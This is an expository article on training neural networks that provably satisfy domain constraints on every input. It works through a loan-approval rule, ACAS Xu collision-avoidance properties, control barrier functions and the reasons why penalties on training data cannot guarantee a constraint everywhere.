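# Learning models that provably satisfy domain constraints on every input

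## What does it mean for a model to satisfy a constraint on every input?

A domain constraint is a rule on a model's behaviour that must hold for every input in a stated set, including inputs absent from the training data. For example, a bank may require its lending model to refuse everyone below a certain income, or an engineer may require that a controller never send a motor more current than the motor can take. Ordinary training often produces models that follow such rules on most inputs. A smaller line of research, which draws on formal verification and mathematical optimisation, aims to produce models that provably follow them on every input in the set.

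### Models and training

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Write it f_w(x), where x is the input (say, the details of a loan applicant as a list of numbers) and w stands for all the adjustable numbers together, the weights. A neural network builds this function out of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed "activation" function. A popular choice of activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives a network of three such units that fits on one line:

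g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) + 2σ(x − 1)

Its graph is a tent between x = 0 and x = 1, rising from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and falling back to 0. The graphs of larger ReLU networks are also made of straight pieces joined at creases.

Training chooses the weights. In the standard procedure, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set out, one starts from training data, a list of m example inputs x_i with their right answers y_i. One picks a loss function L that measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer, and averages it over the examples:

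(1/m) · [L(f_w(x_1), y_1) + … + L(f_w(x_m), y_m)]

Gradient descent then lowers this average in small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average fastest. The average has m terms, one for each example, and no term for any other input.

### The learning problem and the loan rule

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2021), in *SaDe*, add a requirement to this procedure. Given training data D, a loss, a family of functions f_w and a set K of constraints, the task is to find weights for which f_w provably satisfies K, and among all such weights the ones with the least loss:

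minimise L(f_w, D) over all w for which f_w satisfies every constraint in K

A model must both learn the task and satisfy the constraint. A model that refuses every loan applicant obeys any rule about whom to refuse, but no bank would want it. Min and Azizan (2024) make the same point in *HardNet* with a rule that the output must stay below 1, which a model can satisfy by always returning the same number below 1. The word "provably" also matters, because a model may obey a rule without anyone being able to prove that it does.

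For neural networks, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, concentrate on constraints of one general form:

for all x in [l_1, u_1] × … × [l_n, u_n]: if x satisfies P, then f_w(x) satisfies C

The product of intervals is a box that contains every input whose n features each lie between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. This box is the input domain. P is a condition on the input and C is a condition on the output, though C may also mention the input, as in "predicted spending must not exceed household income". Some other rules, such as those that compare two applicants, need a second input in the formula. The user must be able to write P in terms of the features. The rule "If an object comes in front of the vehicle, the vehicle must stop" has the right form, but the features of a camera image are pixels, and Goyal and colleagues concede that finding the pixels that show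 a moving object is a separate prediction problem, which their method does not cover.

One of the test cases in *SaDe* is a rule for a lender. The data describe 614 loan applicants by eleven features. The model computes a score, and a positive score means approval. The lender must refuse every applicant who has no credit history and an income below 5,000 dollars:

for all x in the box: if credit history(x) = 0 and income(x) < 5000, then f_w(x) < 0

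A rule that must hold "for all x in the box" can't be reduced to a finite list of checks, because income varies continuously and there is always another income between any two. If the rule only had to hold "for all x in the training data", it would require at most 614 checks, which a computer could finish immediately.

A simple example shows what the stronger wording adds. Suppose the lender uses only income m, in thousands of dollars from 0 to 20, and credit history h, which is 0 or 1, with the score a·m + c·h + b. Three training applicants fall under the rule, with incomes of 1,800, 2,900 and 4,200 dollars. If a = 1 and b = −4.5, they score −2.7, −1.6 and −0.3, so the model refuses all three. But a new applicant with no credit history and an income of 4,800 dollars would score +0.3, so the model would approve the loan and break the rule, even though it satisfied the rule for every training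 applicant.

A straight line is highest at one end of an interval, so checking the score at the two ends covers all of the infinitely many incomes below 5,000 dollars. The score must be negative at m = 0, which means b < 0, and it must not be above zero at m = 5, which means 5a + b ≤ 0. The weights above break the second inequality (5 − 4.5 is positive), while a = 1 and b = −5 satisfy both.

The condition also depends on features that the rule never mentions. Suppose the toy model has a third feature, the size of the loan on a scale from 0 to 1, with weight d. The rule must hold for every loan size, including the worst case, which requires b + max(0, d) < 0 and 5a + b + max(0, d) ≤ 0. Each further feature tightens the condition in the same way. For a linear model, school algebra is still enough to find the condition. A network with hidden layers has more creases, its highest score need not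 be at a corner of the box, and nobody can read the condition off the formula.

The gap between the two wordings also appears in experiments. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on a version of the loan data with 492 applicants. Networks trained with either of two kinds of penalty for breaking the rule got a perfect score for obeying it on the data points. The researchers then used a program to search near each known applicant for counterexamples, meaning inputs in the domain on which the model breaks the rule. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed each to change by at most 0.1. For about 0.2% of applicants, on average, the program found a nearby invented applicant whom the network wrongly approved. This failure was rare, though the rate varied considerably between runs. The earlier *SaDe* experiments had found no such counterexamples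 for linear models with the same rule. But a search near known applicants leaves most of the box unexamined.

Researchers also use "everywhere" in a weaker sense. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) note that many methods impose a requirement only on average over the data. A lender could meet an average requirement, such as a negative mean score among low earners without credit history, and still approve some of them. The paper's constraints apply to individual inputs and must hold with probability one over the data distribution, so any violations must be confined to a set of inputs with probability zero. Because a learner sees only samples from that distribution, the paper's standard for successful learning is weaker still. It requires that, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the rule holds on all but a small share ε of future inputs.

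A constraint on the whole box does not depend on how likely each input is, so it covers an applicant who tailors the form to get past the model as well as a typical one. But the box also contains combinations that no real person will ever submit, and the model may have to give up some accuracy to satisfy the constraint on them.

### Hard constraints, penalties and rules about structure

The constraints in the learning problem are hard: no accepted model may break them, whatever the gain in accuracy. The more common practice is to add a penalty to the loss, also called a soft constraint:

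loss + λ · (average violation on the training data)

For the loan rule, the violation could be max(0, f_w(x)) for each training applicant to whom the rule applies, which is zero for refusals and large for confident approvals. The number λ sets how much violations count relative to the loss. Training can still produce a violation if it lowers the loss by more than λ times the violation. Even when λ is very large, the penalty applies only at training points.

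In the loan data, 30 of the 614 applicants have labels that break the rule. Goyal and colleagues chose such data on purpose, because records of past decisions may contain a bias that the user does not want the model to learn. With a penalty, the outcome for these applicants depends on λ, whereas a hard constraint forces the model to contradict all 30 labels. Ordinary accuracy would therefore be misleading, so the researchers measured accuracy only on test applicants whose labels respect the rule.

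The loan rule concerns what the model does, while other constraints concern its structure. *SaDe* calls the first type "semantic" and the second "syntactic". For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of questions about the input, and a user may want no chain longer than five questions. Anyone can check this maximum depth by looking at the tree, without considering any applicants. But limiting the depth doesn't enforce the loan rule, because a tree of depth five can still approve anybody.

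Sometimes, though, a model's structure guarantees that it satisfies a constraint. XGBoost, a widely used program that builds collections of decision trees, lets the user keep two features out of the same tree, which rules out any interaction between their effects. A network whose last step is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) produces outputs between 0 and 1, whatever its weights. Where such a trick exists, it provides a guarantee with the least effort. Goyal and colleagues regard the set of tricks as limited and ad hoc, and the constraints they can guarantee depend on the type of model.

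### Why the input domain has limits

*SaDe* requires the rule to hold only within limits on each feature, because Z3, the constraint solver that did the proving, became very slow on unbounded domains. The limits also exclude few realistic inputs, since a person's age lies between 0 and 150 and a pixel's value between 0 and 255. If the user doesn't supply limits, Goyal and colleagues use the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data. The resulting box still extends well beyond the data, since it includes combinations such as the lowest recorded income with the largest recorded loan.

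The toy lender example gives another reason to limit inputs to a box. If the loan size could be any number, positive or negative, then any nonzero weight d would push the score above zero for some extreme loan, so a linear model could obey the rule only by ignoring loan size. With limits, the model can use loan size and still obey the rule, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the box.

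### Universal approximation

A natural thought is that a large enough network would make the whole problem go away. Neural networks have a property called universal approximation: as Petersen and Zech explain, a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded domain that includes its edges, if it has enough neurons. Put formally, for every such function f and every tolerance ε > 0 there are a network and weights w with

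|f_w(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain

The statement covers every x, not just the training points. Suppose the ideal function f obeys the rule. Some network lies within a millionth of f everywhere, but this doesn't guarantee that the network obeys the rule too.

A network that closely approximates a function satisfying a constraint can still violate the constraint. Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers*, explain this using the set of allowed outputs. If the target function f always outputs values in this set, a network within ε of f always outputs values within ε of the set, but every one of them could be just outside it. Whether such a small violation matters depends on the use. It does in their example of solvency rules for financial firms, where a breach of any size brings a large fine.

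A construction in Ye's textbook illustrates the failure. It approximates f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1 by dividing the interval into 2^m equal parts and drawing a straight chord between the points on the curve at the ends of each part. A ReLU network with 15m − 4 weights can reproduce these chords exactly, and its largest error is 1/2^(2m+2). For m = 10, the network has 146 weights and an error below one part in four million.

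Suppose we now require f_w(x) ≤ x². The target satisfies this rule with equality. But the curve bends upwards, so every chord lies above it except at its two ends, and the network violates the rule at every point between the dividing lines. Raising m shrinks the violations without removing them. If the training points happened to be the marked points, the network would have zero loss and satisfy the rule on all its training data. In this case, subtracting 1/2^(2m+2) from the output makes the network satisfy the rule everywhere with the same maximum error. Closeness to the target therefore doesn't distinguish the network that satisfies the rule from the one that violates it.

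Min and Azizan point out that this problem arises mainly where the target only just meets the constraint. If the target stays more than ε away from the limit, any network within ε of the target also satisfies the constraint. A lender who wants to approve applicants without credit history who earn 5,000 dollars or more has no such margin. A continuous score that is negative below 5,000 dollars and positive above it must be zero at 5,000, so a slight error there can approve someone who earns 4,990. The lender could aim for a score of −0.1 or lower for everyone the rule covers, but continuity would then force refusals for some people who earn slightly more than 5,000 dollars. The lender would also need to know that the trained network stays within 0.1 of this target over the whole box, and the training loss measures the error only at the training points.

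## Which kinds of constraint call for a guarantee?

A guarantee is worth the effort when a single violation can do serious harm, or when somebody has a reason to look for violations. People often add a rule to training to get a better model from less data, and Goyal and colleagues accept that a penalty may be good enough for that purpose. Little is at stake in one of their test cases, where a model that sorts 793 songs into genres must label every Beatles song rock or pop, since a mistake would only give a listener an odd playlist.

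How hard a rule is to guarantee depends on its form. Some rules restrict only the output, while others relate the output to the input or compare the model's outputs on two different inputs. A rule may also concern a physical system that the model controls, in which case the proof also requires a model of that system.

| Constraint | Formula | Example | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | A generator's predicted output stays within its limits | Output alone |
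| Joint limit | f_1(x) + … + f_k(x) ≤ b(x) | Predicted expenses do not exceed household income | Several outputs, often the input as well |
| Conditional rule | if P(x), then f(x) satisfies C | With another aircraft dead ahead, the advice is to turn | Output, within a region of inputs |
| Relation between two inputs | if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A broader database query never gets a lower size estimate | Two runs of the model |
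| Robustness near an input | if x′ is within δ of x, then both get the same label | A small sensor error does not change the advice | Output, within a small region around x |
| Rule over time | if the system starts in a safe state, it stays in safe states | A car never comes within two metres of a wall | The model and a model of the world |

### Limits on the outputs

A box sets fixed lower and upper limits for each output. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) study a network that steers a small gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. The network returns the position of the centre of mass, which can only range from 0.181 to 0.193. These limits are the same for every input, so a designer could guarantee them without further proof by rescaling a sigmoid to span the range.

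A joint limit is harder because it ties several outputs together. In another of Goyal and colleagues' test cases, a model predicts five kinds of expense for a household from 13 features, under two rules:

expense_1 + … + expense_5 ≤ income(x)

going out ≤ 0.05 · income(x)

Suppose a household earns 3,000 dollars and the model predicts five expenses of 700 dollars each. Each expense is far below the income, but they add up to 3,500 dollars, which breaks the rule that total expenses cannot exceed income. Capping each expense at 600 dollars would fix the total, but it would also rule out a household that spends 1,000 dollars on food and little on anything else, which the rule allows. No set of separate caps is equivalent to this rule. The data contain 862 violations among 1,000 households, so a model that fits the data closely will often break the rules.

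Both rules also depend on the input, because income is one of the features. Min and Azizan cover boxes and joint limits with one formula:

b_l(x) ≤ A(x)f(x) ≤ b_u(x) for every x

Here A(x) is a matrix of coefficients. To keep total expenses within income, A(x) is a row of five ones and the upper limit b_u(x) is the income. Min and Azizan compared earlier methods and found that several that guarantee inequalities work only when the limits are the same for every input. Some of these start from a point inside the allowed set and move outwards, so if the set changed with the input, they would need a new starting point for each input.

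Power grids have constraints of both types. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that check trained networks. One set of test problems uses networks that predict how to run a grid for a given demand. Generator outputs and voltages must stay between lower and upper bounds, and the power on each line must stay within its limits. At every junction, the net power must equal the sum of the flows on the connected lines. This last rule is an equality, so an error of any size breaks it, and checking it involves sines and cosines. For these problems, the programs therefore have to check only whether the worst violation stays below a tolerance.

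### Conditional safety rules

Many safety rules, like the loan rule, apply only in certain situations. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement.

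Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The network returns a score for each of five options, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

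Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs, and they wrote down ten properties to prove. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

for all inputs with
1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet,
−0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians,
relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians,
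own speed ≥ 980 feet per second and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second:
the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

At these speeds the two aircraft cover the distance between them in less than a second. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three handle encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the vertical separation will last at least another minute.

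Property 3 doesn't prescribe a particular turn. Flinkow and colleagues regard this as typical of controllers, where the designer wants to exclude unsafe actions and leave the rest open. Some other properties are more specific, such as Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

The value of such a proof depends on the condition P. Relative headings run from −π to π, and both ends of this range describe an exactly head-on course. Property 3 covers headings from 3.10 to π, which includes only slight deviations to one side. An intruder that deviates just as slightly to the other side has a heading near −3.14, so a proof of property 3 doesn't cover it.

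A condition can also demand too much. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 8 requires the network to either repeat its previous advice or answer "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and that advice was "weak left". The counterexample to this property, by contrast, confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

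The competition's test problems from Collins Aerospace have the same form. They use networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, so that mechanics can replace the part when it needs replacing and not on a fixed schedule. The if-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges:

if l ≤ x ≤ u, then a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

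When P describes a box of inputs, as it does here, only the output remains to be constrained. But P doesn't always describe a box. Some of the drone's rules apply when it is close to its intended path, and whether it is close depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together. Flinkow and colleagues concede that their method can't represent such a region exactly, because it needs constant limits for each input.

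### Rules that compare two inputs

A lender may want a guarantee that earning more never lowers an applicant's score. Goyal and colleagues define this property, monotonicity in feature i, as follows:

for all x, x′ in the box: if x_i ≤ x′_i and x_j = x′_j for every j ≠ i, then f_w(x) ≤ f_w(x′)

The toy lender's score a·m + c·h + b is monotonic in income exactly when a ≥ 0. The competition includes a less obvious case, networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, which databases use to plan their work. A broader query can't match fewer records than a narrower one, so its estimate should not be lower.

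Fairness rules can have a similar form. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a model for criminal sentencing, where two people who differ only in ethnicity should have the same predicted probability of going to jail:

for all x, x′ in the box: if x_j = x′_j for every j except ethnicity, then f_w(x) = f_w(x′)

A model satisfies this rule exactly when its output doesn't depend on the ethnicity feature, so a designer can enforce it by deleting that feature. But the model can still treat ethnic groups differently through other features, such as home address, because the rule only compares people for whom those features are equal.

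A counterexample to either rule consists of two inputs, so no single prediction can violate the rule. A method that corrects one output at a time cannot determine which of the two predictions is wrong. A verifier can handle such a rule by placing two copies of the network side by side and linking their inputs, but this doubles the number of neurons. The competition's property format could not express several runs of one network until version 2.0, released in 2026. That year's contest included a new set of monotonicity problems for the ACAS Xu networks.

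Robustness also seems to compare two inputs. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if small changes to x never change its label:

for all x′: if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ δ for every i, then x′ gets the same label as x

Since x is a known input, anyone can compute its label in advance. The remaining constraint is a conditional rule on a small box, which needs only one copy of the network. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At one input, they found a counterexample within δ = 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025. At another, they proved there was none within 0.1.

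Letting x range over the whole box as well would make the rule useless. One can walk from any input to any other in steps no longer than δ. If no step may change the label, every input in the box must have the same one. Katz and colleagues' global version therefore limits the change in the scores:

for all x, x′: if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ δ for every i, then each score changes by at most ε

This does require two copies of the network, and they could prove it only for small networks.

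### Rules about a system over time

The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern one piece of advice. Even a proof of all ten would not show that two aircraft miss each other, since that depends on how they move after each piece of advice. A proof about a system over time needs a model of the world, usually an equation

dx/dt = F(x, u)

which gives the rate of change of the state x (positions and speeds, for instance) under a control action u. The network is the controller, so u = f_w(x).

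Nobody can simulate every possible future of such a system. Engineers look instead for a function of the state, called a certificate, whose conditions they can check at each state separately. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a target state x_g. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, define it by three conditions:

V(x_g) = 0
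V(x) > 0 for every other state x
dV/dt ≤ 0 for every state x

V behaves like energy, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes as the system moves. If V never rises, a system that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. If V strictly falls everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to the target. One of the competition's problems is to find a proof of this kind for a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The quadrotor's equation of motion is itself a small neural network that approximates the real dynamics.

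Safety means that the system never enters a bad state, whether or not it ever reaches a goal. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states by a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, h is a control barrier function if in every state there is an available action u that achieves

dh/dt ≥ −αh

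where α is a fixed positive number. The controller must then choose such an action in every state.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall and must stay at least two metres away from it. Let d be the distance in metres, let the controller set the speed v directly, and let h = d − 2. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 2). With α = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at up to 10 metres per second at a distance of 22 metres and up to 1 metre per second at 4 metres, and it must stop at 2 metres.

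To leave the safe states, h would have to fall through zero. But at h = 0 the condition says dh/dt ≥ 0, so h can't fall any further. More precisely, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative if the system starts in a safe state. For a controller that acts in separate time steps, the argument is even shorter. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the condition

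h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t), with η between 0 and 1

If h is not negative now, it stays that way at every later step. The continuous version also needs some technical assumptions, such as a controller whose action doesn't jump as the state changes.

Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 in every state would also keep the car safe, but the car could then never move closer to the wall. The term −αh lets it approach while there is room.

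In many systems, the action u affects dx/dt linearly. The barrier condition is then a linear limit on u that depends on the state, the same form as the limit on household expenses. A method that can enforce such limits on a network's output can therefore keep the system safe for all future time, given a correct equation of motion and a suitable h.

Finding h can be the hard part. A real car's controller sets the brakes, not the speed directly, and no brakes can stop a car within one metre from 10 metres per second. So d − 2 is not a barrier function for a real car, because the car can be in a "safe" state and still be unable to avoid the wall. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this and gives h = d − 2 − v²/(2b), where b is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce.

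### Local and global properties

Constraints of the same form can cover very different shares of the input domain. A local property applies to the region around one data point, while a global property applies to a region the user describes without reference to any data point.

The line between them is not always sharp. Flinkow and colleagues count all ten ACAS Xu properties as global, because their limits come from the physical meaning of distances, angles and speeds. Another set of competition problems asks for barrier-like certificates that must hold throughout a bounded state space, and its proposers contrast this with ACAS Xu, which covers only part of the state space. The ACAS Xu properties themselves vary widely in how much they cover. Property 3 covers a 300-foot band of a distance that can exceed 60,000 feet. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large,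 covers every direction and heading and almost the whole range of distances and speeds, and Katz and colleagues' verifier ran out of time on it.

Proving that a constraint holds near each data point doesn't prove that it holds for every input. If eleven features each run from 0 to 1, a cube that extends 0.1 to either side of a data point fills at most 0.2^11 of the input space. Even 614 such cubes, one for each applicant in a data set the size of the loan data, would fill only about 0.001% of it. The cubes may contain a much larger share of new applicants, who tend to resemble old ones, but an unusual applicant may fall outside all of them.

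Local results can still show how common a model's failures are and where they occur, which is useful for repairing it. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes checks of an industrial wildfire detector for monotonicity around 2,011 samples. The verifier proved the property for 56.39% of them and found counterexamples for the other 43.61%. If the property had been required on every input, the first counterexample would have been enough to reject the detector.

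Conditions on images are hard to state in terms of pixels, so a local property is often the only kind a user can write down. The user can start from a labelled picture and require that small changes to it leave the label unchanged. This approach works less well for text. Flinkow and colleagues note that a small cube around the list of numbers that represents one sentence may not contain any other valid sentence. In lending and aviation, the features have plain meanings, so a user can state the rule for the whole domain.

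## Why can training on data not guarantee a constraint everywhere?

The loss and the penalty depend only on the model's outputs at the training inputs. Write their weighted sum as

R(w) = (1/m) · Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i) + λ · (1/m) · Σ v(f_w(x_i))

where v is the size of the violation. Suppose two networks give the same outputs at all m training inputs. Then R is the same for both, even if one obeys the rule on the whole box and the other breaks it. So a low value of R, or even R = 0, can't rule out a violation at some other input.

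Such pairs of networks are easy to construct. The three-ReLU tent described earlier can cover any interval from a to b with midpoint c:

t(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − b)

The tent is positive between a and b and zero everywhere else. A finite set of training inputs always leaves gaps, so we can put a tent in a gap, multiply it by a large number and add it to the network. This changes the outputs only inside the gap. With many features, a tent in one feature is enough. For example, the 614 loan applicants have at most 614 different incomes. Adding a tall tent between two neighbouring incomes below 5,000 dollars raises the score of every possible applicant in that gap, including those without a credit history, but doesn't change the scores of the 614 known applicants.

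Gradient descent also uses the gradient of R, but the gradient has the same limitation. By the chain rule,

∇R(w) = (1/m) · Σ [L′(f_w(x_i)) + λ · v′(f_w(x_i))] · ∇f_w(x_i)

The bracket is the rate at which the loss and penalty change with the output at x_i, and the last factor is the rate at which that output changes with the weights. Again, there is one term for each training input and none for any other input. With squared-error loss, all the brackets are zero and training stops when the model fits every label exactly and every training output is strictly within the limit.

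### A worked example

Let the rule be f(x) ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The training inputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, all with the target 0.5, and the network is

f(x) = 0.5 + 20 · [ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

At x = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, all three ReLUs are zero, so the output is 0.5. At x = 1, the bracket is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, so the output is again 0.5. The squared loss is therefore zero. The penalty max(0, f(x) − 1) is also zero at all four points, and it stays zero under small changes to the weights because every output is well below 1.

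The gradient is also zero. The three ReLUs are active at x = 1, so changing one of their weights would generally change f(1). But the derivative of the squared error with respect to f(1) is 2(f(1) − 0.5), which is zero when the fit is exact. Gradient descent would therefore leave this network unchanged for any value of λ.

But f(0.7) = 0.5 + 20 · 0.1 = 2.5. The network violates the rule for every x between 0.625 and 0.775, which is 15% of the domain. The constant function f(x) = 0.5 has the same loss, the same penalty and a zero gradient, but it satisfies the rule everywhere.

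### Would training find such a network?

The network above was built by hand, and gradient descent from random starting weights might never reach it. Gradient descent favours some solutions over others with the same loss, a tendency called implicit bias. If this bias reliably favoured networks without hidden bumps, the problem would matter less in practice.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the bias of gradient descent can instead favor a non-robust network, even when a robust one exists. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort points into two classes. The points have d features and length √d, and they lie nearly at right angles to one another. For such data, there is a network that classifies every training point correctly and changes a point's label only if the point moves at least a distance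 proportional to √d. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges instead to a network for which one small vector, added to the points of one class and subtracted from those of the other, changes the label of every training point. In the clearest case, the length of this vector stays bounded as d grows, while the length of the points grows.

This happens because training with the usual classification losses moves towards a network that separates the training points with small weights, and small weights don't keep the points far from the boundary between the classes. The theorem requires fewer training points than features, or at least few points exactly at the margin, but in experiments with much larger data sets the same vector still changed almost all the labels. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) contains a similar proof for data in well-separated clusters. These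 results concern labels near data points, not arbitrary constraints, but they remove any general reason to expect gradient descent to tend towards networks that satisfy them.

Trained networks behave like the handmade one. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, fitted an increasing function to 100 noisy observations of a curve that slopes slightly downwards in the middle. They penalised negative slopes at 200 grid points, then checked the trained network at 10,000 points. Only 2 of 100 runs with different random starts produced a network with no violations. The penalty still reduced the average share of check points with a violation from 24% to 0.6%, and the remaining violations were tiny.

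Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the failures to the penalty's gradient, which is zero wherever the rule already holds. The data loss can then push the slope below zero again, and the penalty takes effect only after that happens, so the network moves back and forth across the limit. When they switched to a more flexible network built from sine functions, the penalty fell to zero but violations remained between the grid points, as in the worked example.

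### More data

A fifth training point at x = 0.7 would have exposed the bump. Random points would probably have found it too. If they are drawn uniformly from the domain, the chance that 20 of them all miss the violation is 0.85^20, or about 4%. But a bump of the same height can be a thousand times narrower, and then 1,000 random points have an 86% chance of all missing the violation.

Let p be the probability that a random input breaks the rule. The chance that n independent inputs all obey it is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, this chance would be at most e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n clean samples, we can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses the same bound, (1 − ε)^N, in its proof.

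A lender who tests a model on 1,000 new applicants and finds no violations can conclude that the violation rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate just under that would still produce almost 300 wrong approvals among the next 100,000 applicants. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system had been independent and free of violations, the same calculation would give an upper limit of two violations per million encounters.

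The samples have to be new, because training has already adjusted the model to behave well at the training points. They must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) give the example of SATNet, a network that learns to solve Sudoku puzzles. It solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, as in training, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits, although the rules were the same. Kong and colleagues add that accuracy describes a whole distribution, so a user can't tell from even 99.9% accuracy whether a particular answer is valid.

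Random samples can also miss violations that lie close to almost every data point. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a rule that no output may change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 99.30% of images correctly. For each test image, they drew one random altered image from the permitted region and searched the same region for one that broke the rule. The network satisfied the rule on 85.64% of the random images and 0.49% of those found by the search. They also tested a drone controller with a rule that it must pitch down when far above its path. It satisfied the rule on 96.88% of random inputs and 34.38% of those found by the search.

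Training on data cannot guarantee a constraint everywhere because the constraint is a claim about every input. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that, for computer programs, one bad run is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite list of passed tests covers every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

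### A grid and a limit on the slope

A finite list of tests can nevertheless prove the rule if we also know something about the inputs in between. A narrow, tall bump needs steep sides, so a limit on the slope is enough. Suppose we know that, for all x and x′ in the domain,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 10 · |x − x′|

To prove f(x) ≤ 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, evaluate the network at the 50 points 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99. Every x in the interval lies within 0.01 of one of them. If all 50 outputs are at most 0.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1, then

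f(x) ≤ 0.9 + 10 · 0.01 = 1 for every x in the interval

This is a complete proof that doesn't rely on probability. The network in the worked example exceeds the slope limit, because it rises by 2 between 0.6 and 0.7, a slope of 20. With the correct limit, the grid would need 100 points, and the network would violate the constraint at several of them.

The slope limit must itself hold everywhere, so it has to be calculated from the weights, not from slopes measured at sample points. In the example, the slope at any x is the sum of whichever of the numbers 20, −40 and 20 belong to active ReLUs, or zero if no ReLU is active. Adding the absolute values of all three numbers gives a safe limit of 80 without further analysis, but this is four times the true maximum and would require 400 grid points.

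The number of features is a more serious obstacle. The household expense data have 13. If the output changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any single feature, the same margin requires 50 points along each feature, or 50^13 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 points in total. A computer that evaluated the network a billion times a second would need nearly 400,000 years to evaluate it at all of them.

The same growth affects penalties at sampled points. Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to be convex, that is, to curve upwards in every direction, and evaluated the penalty at 10,000 new points in each training step. With two inputs, the penalty left violations in all five runs. With three inputs, the worst violations were about ten times larger. Their own method trains a second network, whose outputs always satisfy the constraint, as a target for the first. It produced no measured violations with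 two inputs, but with four or five inputs both methods left violations in every run. The researchers attribute these violations to the density of the points, which falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

### A larger penalty

Increasing λ changes nothing in the worked example because the penalty is zero at every training point. A larger λ can reduce violations only at points where the penalty is positive.

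Even at the training points, a penalty with a fixed weight λ may not enforce the constraint. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) points out that, for models such as neural networks, minimising loss plus penalty can produce a model that violates the constraint, or one that satisfies it but is not accurate enough. The usual theorems about learning from samples apply to the sum of loss and penalty, so they don't guarantee anything about the constraint by itself.

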